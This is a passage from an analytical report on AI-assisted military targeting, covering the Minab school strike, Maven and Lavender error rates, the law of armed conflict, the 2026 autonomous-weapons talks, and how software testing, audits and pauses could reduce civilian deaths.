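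Van Roo applies the argument to the school by imagining a language model that compares each proposed target's record with newer sources. The model finds a satellite image with playground equipment, a news story about the school's opening and an education report with enrolment figures. Since all three contradict the label, it sends the file back to a person. He answers the objection that AI was already in use and didn't catch the error by pointing out that nobody had used it for this check.

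A check for outdated labels can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 proposed sites have outdated labels, and the check finds nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 59 warnings, of which only 15% are right. That error rate would be catastrophic in a target list, but a wrong warning only takes up some of an analyst's time. At half an hour per site, reviewing the 59 flagged sites takes about 30 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

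Maven's supplier, Palantir, already sells software that does part of this check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a target. It always checks the military's global no-strike list of protected sites, and users can add other data. The company's engineers concede that the list can be out of date, and suggest adding phone locations, recent photos and reports from aid workers. Whether the software would have found the school in Minab depends on which lists the user had selected.

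The reports about Minab also suggest a serious weakness in the safeguard argument. An analyst noticed that the site had changed, and the targeting platform reportedly warned that its intelligence was old. If both accounts are right, the military had the information it needed and failed to act on it. Another warning might have made no difference. A check would be more useful if it blocked approval until a named person had resolved the discrepancy, though commanders in a hurry would press for a way around it.

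Nobody has measured how many lives such a system would save. Van Roo estimates that language models could improve targeting accuracy by 5–8%. Assuming that 3–5% of decisions lead to a civilian casualty incident, he expects two to four fewer incidents per 1,000 decisions. The assumed incident rate is reasonable, since Airwars' count for Yemen is about 3%, but the accuracy gain is his own rough estimate. He also accepts that leaders may order more strikes if strikes become more precise. 5–9% more strikes would cancel the benefit.

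An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in wartime records. To reliably detect an 8% reduction from a rate of 4%, researchers would need more than 50,000 decisions made with the software and as many made without it. Van Roo's proposal to rerun old target files with and without a language model is more practical. The testers would have to remove everything published after each strike, since any model can now find the school in Minab. They would also need many correctly labeled files to measure false warnings.

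### Central Command's new checks

Since Minab, Central Command has adopted part of this approach. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

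Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one target list, the database keeps the wrong label until somebody changes it, and the building could appear on the next list. The new checks also depend on what people outside the military have recorded. A city school with a website and a decade of news coverage is easy to find, but a clinic that opened in a basement last week, or a warehouse where displaced families now sleep, may have left no trace online.

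There is no public evidence yet of whether the changes work, and some defence officials and outside experts still fear that wrong intelligence will lead to deadly errors. A period without another disaster like Minab would not prove much, because disasters on that scale were rare before the changes too. Central Command could provide better evidence by publishing the number of targets the new checks have flagged, the number of those that turned out to be civilian, and the number that commanders approved despite a warning.

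## How much error the law allows and what testing could prove

A commander who kills civilians by mistake has not necessarily broken the law of armed conflict. That depends on what the commander knew, what else they could have found out, and what they did about any doubt. The law sets no maximum error rate for people or software.

### The rules that bear on error

The most basic rule, distinction, allows an army to attack only fighters and military objectives. If it doubts whether a person is a civilian, it must presume that they are. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, contains this presumption and a similar one for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as homes and schools.

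Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify a target and minimise harm to civilians. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The information commanders use must be up to date, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

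The proportionality rule forbids an attack expected to cause harm to civilian bystanders that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A 10% chance that the target himself is a civilian raises doubt about whether the army may attack him at all, which a separate rule governs. An army that treats mistakes about a target's status "statistically", as one Israeli officer put it, risks merging the two rules.

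States disagree about how strong the presumption is. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, although many of its rules bind them as customary law. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Since a 2023 revision of its law of war manual, US commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. The manual gives no percentage for how strong that information must be.

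Hathaway and Khan report that after a 2019 US strike at Baghuz in Syria, Central Command counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another 60 people as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The presumption of civilian status applies to the decision to attack rather than the count afterwards, but an army that leaves doubtful cases out of its civilian toll will find fewer mistakes to learn from.

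### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Intentionally killing a civilian is a war crime, but an attacker who honestly and reasonably believes his target is a fighter does not have that intention. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

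The main dispute is over beliefs that are honest but careless. According to Hathaway and Khan, several international courts have accepted recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) as criminal intent, though not consistently, and a growing number of scholars agree that it can be enough. The US military took a narrower view of its 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. It disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime.

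In reform proposals she wrote without Khan, Hathaway argues that prosecuting more individuals would do little about mistakes caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on states' duty to correct systems that repeatedly cause such mistakes. She leaves open how this duty applies to AI. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Emelie Andersin goes further and argues that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable. When she applies this to Lavender, she relies on the officers' accounts, which the Israeli army rejects.

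If she is right about the law, an army that tests its software and learns that one name in ten is wrong can't later call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. That gives armies a reason not to test, so the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets would have to include testing the software.

### Does a 90% reliable list leave doubt about every name?

Suppose a list names 1,000 men, 900 of them fighters. If an officer knows only that a man is on the list, the chance that the man is a civilian is one in ten. On one view, this is doubt about every man on the list, so the presumption of civilian status protects all 1,000 until other evidence shows which of them are fighters.

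The usual reply is that commanders have always acted on uncertain intelligence. Many informers are surely wrong more than 10% of the time. If a 10% chance of error ruled out an attack, an army could hardly ever attack an enemy who doesn't wear a uniform.

The reply is right that the law doesn't demand certainty. But an officer can ask an informer how he knows this particular man, when he last saw him and whether they have quarrelled, whereas the 90% figure comes from checking other people. That figure may also average over large differences between names. If 800 of the names are 97.5% likely to be fighters and the other 200 are only 60% likely, the list is still 90% accurate, but 80 of its 100 civilians are among those 200. An officer who relied on the average would greatly overestimate how likely those 200 people are to be fighters.

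The duty of precautions is a clearer test than the percentage. If an hour's work on each file would remove most of the civilians from the list, an officer who has that hour and doesn't use it breaches the duty, whether the list is 90% or 99% accurate. If a man appears to be about to fire a rocket and nobody can check further, acting on 90% accuracy might be reasonable. The same figure is much harder to defend for a man asleep at home, since the army can usually wait and find out more.

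An error rate alone therefore can't establish that an attack on a particular person is lawful. The ICRC likewise argues that decisions about a person's status depend on context and can't be reduced to numbers coded into a weapon. A high error rate can still count against an attack. If an army knows that half of the people on a list are civilians, a person's presence on it is a poor reason to believe they are a fighter.

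### What states agreed in 2026

The main international talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The ICRC's paper excludes software that only helps people decide, and weapons whose only autonomous function is locking onto a target chosen in advance. It therefore doesn't cover Lavender or Maven as their users describe them, or the Ukrainian drone whose pilot selects the target on a screen.

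The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits on the weapons it covers. States would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. They would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Few civilian objects resemble a tank, so a weapon that targets only tanks also has fewer chances to make a false match.

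The draft that experts prepared for the talks contained neither limit, but it required testing in realistic and variable conditions, a provision the ICRC wanted to keep.

The decision fell to a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Early on 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

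The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents this as a step towards a pact, while Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls it a setback. Both readings fit the text, which does not settle whether the rules will be binding and lets any state block them. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Before the conference, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarised a Guardian report on the main positions. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding treaty. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them.

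The ICRC says existing law already applies to every strike by an autonomous weapon and forbids strikes whose effects the user can't predict. It wants a treaty because states interpret that law differently. NPR therefore overstates the legal gap when it concludes that these weapons will remain "unregulated" for at least two years.

### Reviews of weapons and software

States that have ratified Additional Protocol I must review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. The ICRC says they must repeat the review if a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects targets. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* calls for similar reviews of decision-support systems that affect the use of weapons or detention. On that view, lowering Lavender's threshold or widening the definition of a Hamas operative would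 seem to require a new review, because either would change who is on the list.

Few rules require this. A group of legal scholars warned that decision-support systems remained largely unregulated, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025). The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its scope is in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

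Congress has considered closing part of the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences target development or recommends attacks, Brian Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

### What a valid test would need

A review depends on accurate test results, and to get them testers first need to know the right answers. They can check a building by sending someone to look or asking people who live nearby, but it is much harder to establish whether a person is a fighter. Lavender's reported figures imply that at least 5.6% of Gaza's adult men were fighters, so a random sample of 3,000 men would include about 170. If the testers mistook just three of those fighters for civilians and the software correctly flagged them, the test would record three false positives that weren't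 errors. To measure a software error rate of one in 1,000, testers would need to mislabel fewer than one man in 1,000.

The test also has to use local people and buildings, and pictures or phone records from the sensors the army will use. The ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose its value in a war, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. A peacetime test would therefore need repeating after families have fled and phone networks have failed.

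Deception makes error rates hard to estimate, because a random sample shows how a system performs in ordinary cases, while an enemy looks for the cases in which it fails. If fighters learn that a phone's history can get its owner killed, they may pass their phones to strangers. Testers would need a team that tries to cause such errors, and would have to report that team's results separately, because nobody knows how often a real enemy would succeed.

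The software should also be tested as part of the whole process. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can spread when several feed into the same decision. For example, a list might be correct for 90% of the people on it, and a tracking program might correctly locate 90% of them. If the errors are independent, an attack based on both would have the right person in the right place only 81% of the time, even though each would score 90% when tested separately.

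### How many trials are enough?

If a system has a true error rate of *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*. If testers see no errors in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than one civilian in 1,000 gets a false flag, they need to test about 3,000 known civilians and get no false flags. If they get any, they need more trials.

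| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A false positive rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. In the imaginary city of a million people and 5,000 fighters, the army would need a rate of about one in 1,900 for nine in ten names on its list to be correct. Showing that a system meets that rate would take about 5,700 trials without an error.

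The trials must also be independent. An error-free result from the National Physical Laboratory's 4,000 walks past police cameras would put the error rate below 0.075% only if each walk were an independent trial. If a false match depends entirely on a person's face, the test has just 401 trials, one for each volunteer, and the limit is ten times higher, at 0.75%.

Results for one setting may not hold in another. Testing three kinds of sensor by day and by night, in four districts, on men and on women, involves 48 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, a complete test would need 144,000 trials. Testers could run fewer by pooling settings that give similar results, but they would first need evidence of that similarity.

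A short test with no errors allowed can also fail good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. With 7,800 trials and up to three errors allowed, it would pass about 45% of the time. Developers might respond by submitting many versions. A system whose true rate is 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the short test by luck, so if a company submitted 14 equally poor versions, at least one would pass about half the time. The testers would have to publish every attempt and test each version on new people.

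A large army could run tests of this size. Face recognition tests already involve millions of photographs. Most of the effort would go into finding out who 3,000 people in a war zone really are, not into running the software.

### What armies publish

No army appears to have published a test of a targeting system that meets these conditions, or even a log like the one London's police publish for their facial recognition cameras. The best-known accuracy figures for Maven became public through a news report that gave no false positive rate.

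The Pentagon's operational testing office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties reportedly lost 90% of its staff. These cuts leave fewer people to test Maven or question the results, though they don't prove that anyone skipped a test.

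According to Hudson, the Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March 2026, and the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. An error rate of 0.1% would mean that 13 or 14 of those strikes hit the wrong target.

The Pentagon could also use the same strikes as a test by drawing a random sample, having outside investigators establish what each target really was, and publishing the share that were wrong. A sample of 300 with no errors would put the rate below 1%. This would measure the whole process, including human review, but the investigators would have to reach the sites or find reliable witnesses.

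### Which errors the remedies would catch

The proposed remedies address different mistakes, so an army that adopts one may still make most of the others.

| Remedy | Errors it could catch | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum threshold | Weak matches accepted on days with too few targets | Civilians whom the training data labels as fighters |
| Second, independent source | Lookalikes and phones that have changed hands | False information that both sources share |
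| Fresh imagery | A school with an old military label | A wrong name, or a family indoors |
| Logs of each decision | Faults that recur, once someone examines the logs | The first strike caused by a fault |
| Pause after grave harm | A repeat of the same disaster | Errors that kill a few people at a time |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | A drone that attacks anyone fitting a profile | A list that a person approves |

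A minimum confidence score is the easiest requirement to impose, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed error rate when the population or the pictures change. It may also lead people to trust the system too much. Andersin warns in her article for the Lieber Institute that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgment. She suggests limiting the role of decision-support systems where civilians are present and slowing decisions.

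The value of a second source depends on how independent it is. Suppose a second source checks the list of 900 fighters and 100 civilians and confirms 90% of the fighters and 20% of the civilians. The list shrinks to 810 fighters and 20 civilians, and its precision rises to 98%. If the second source relies on the same phone records as the first, and confirms 90% of the fighters but 80% of the civilians, precision rises only to 91%. A rule that only requires two sources would treat these cases alike, so it would also need to define what counts as independent, such as a recent sighting to back up phone data.

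Fresh imagery and logs require few resources compared with a strike, and there is little reason to forgo either except in an emergency. But a new image helps only if someone compares it with the target file, and an inspector or a court must be able to see the logs for them to help outsiders. Logs could also show whether a state knew of a recurring fault and did not fix it, the kind of evidence Hathaway's argument about faulty systems requires.

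Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system for comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. The proposal is modelled on software companies' "error budgets", under which a service that fails too often gets no new releases until engineers have fixed it. The school in Minab was hit on the first day of the Iran campaign, so such a rule could have affected thousands of later strikes.

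One objection to a pause is that commanders would keep attacking with older methods, which might be worse. In Minab, the wrong label was in a database that those methods would also have used, so a useful pause would have to cover the database and require staff to recheck similar sites before striking them. An enemy might also fake evidence of a massacre to stop the system, which is a reason to keep the first suspension short while investigators check the evidence.

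An army that paused the system only after a disaster would also miss a steady run of smaller mistakes, which regular audits could catch. If 10% of all strikes hit the wrong person and investigators checked 100 random strikes each month, they would almost certainly find at least one error in the first month. At an error rate of 3%, they would still have a 95% chance of finding one. The army could agree in advance to suspend the system if the audits found too many errors.

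The case for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people draws on the history of landmines. According to the ICRC, states restricted mines in 1980 and 1996, but most then decided this wasn't enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims has since fallen greatly, while anti-vehicle mines remain legal. Opponents can reply that software, unlike a mine, can improve and might one day distinguish fighters from civilians better than a frightened soldier does. The ICRC answers that a person's status can change within seconds, for example when he is wounded or surrenders, and that a general profile is unlikely to capture every sign of this.

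A wider ban would forbid armies from attacking anyone solely because of a biometric or behavioural profile, even if a person approves the strike. It would cover Lavender as the officers describe it, but still let analysts use a list like Lavender's for leads. The ban would be hard to enforce because an army could say that an officer had weighed other evidence when he had only checked that the target was a man. Inspectors would need the logs to check that claim.
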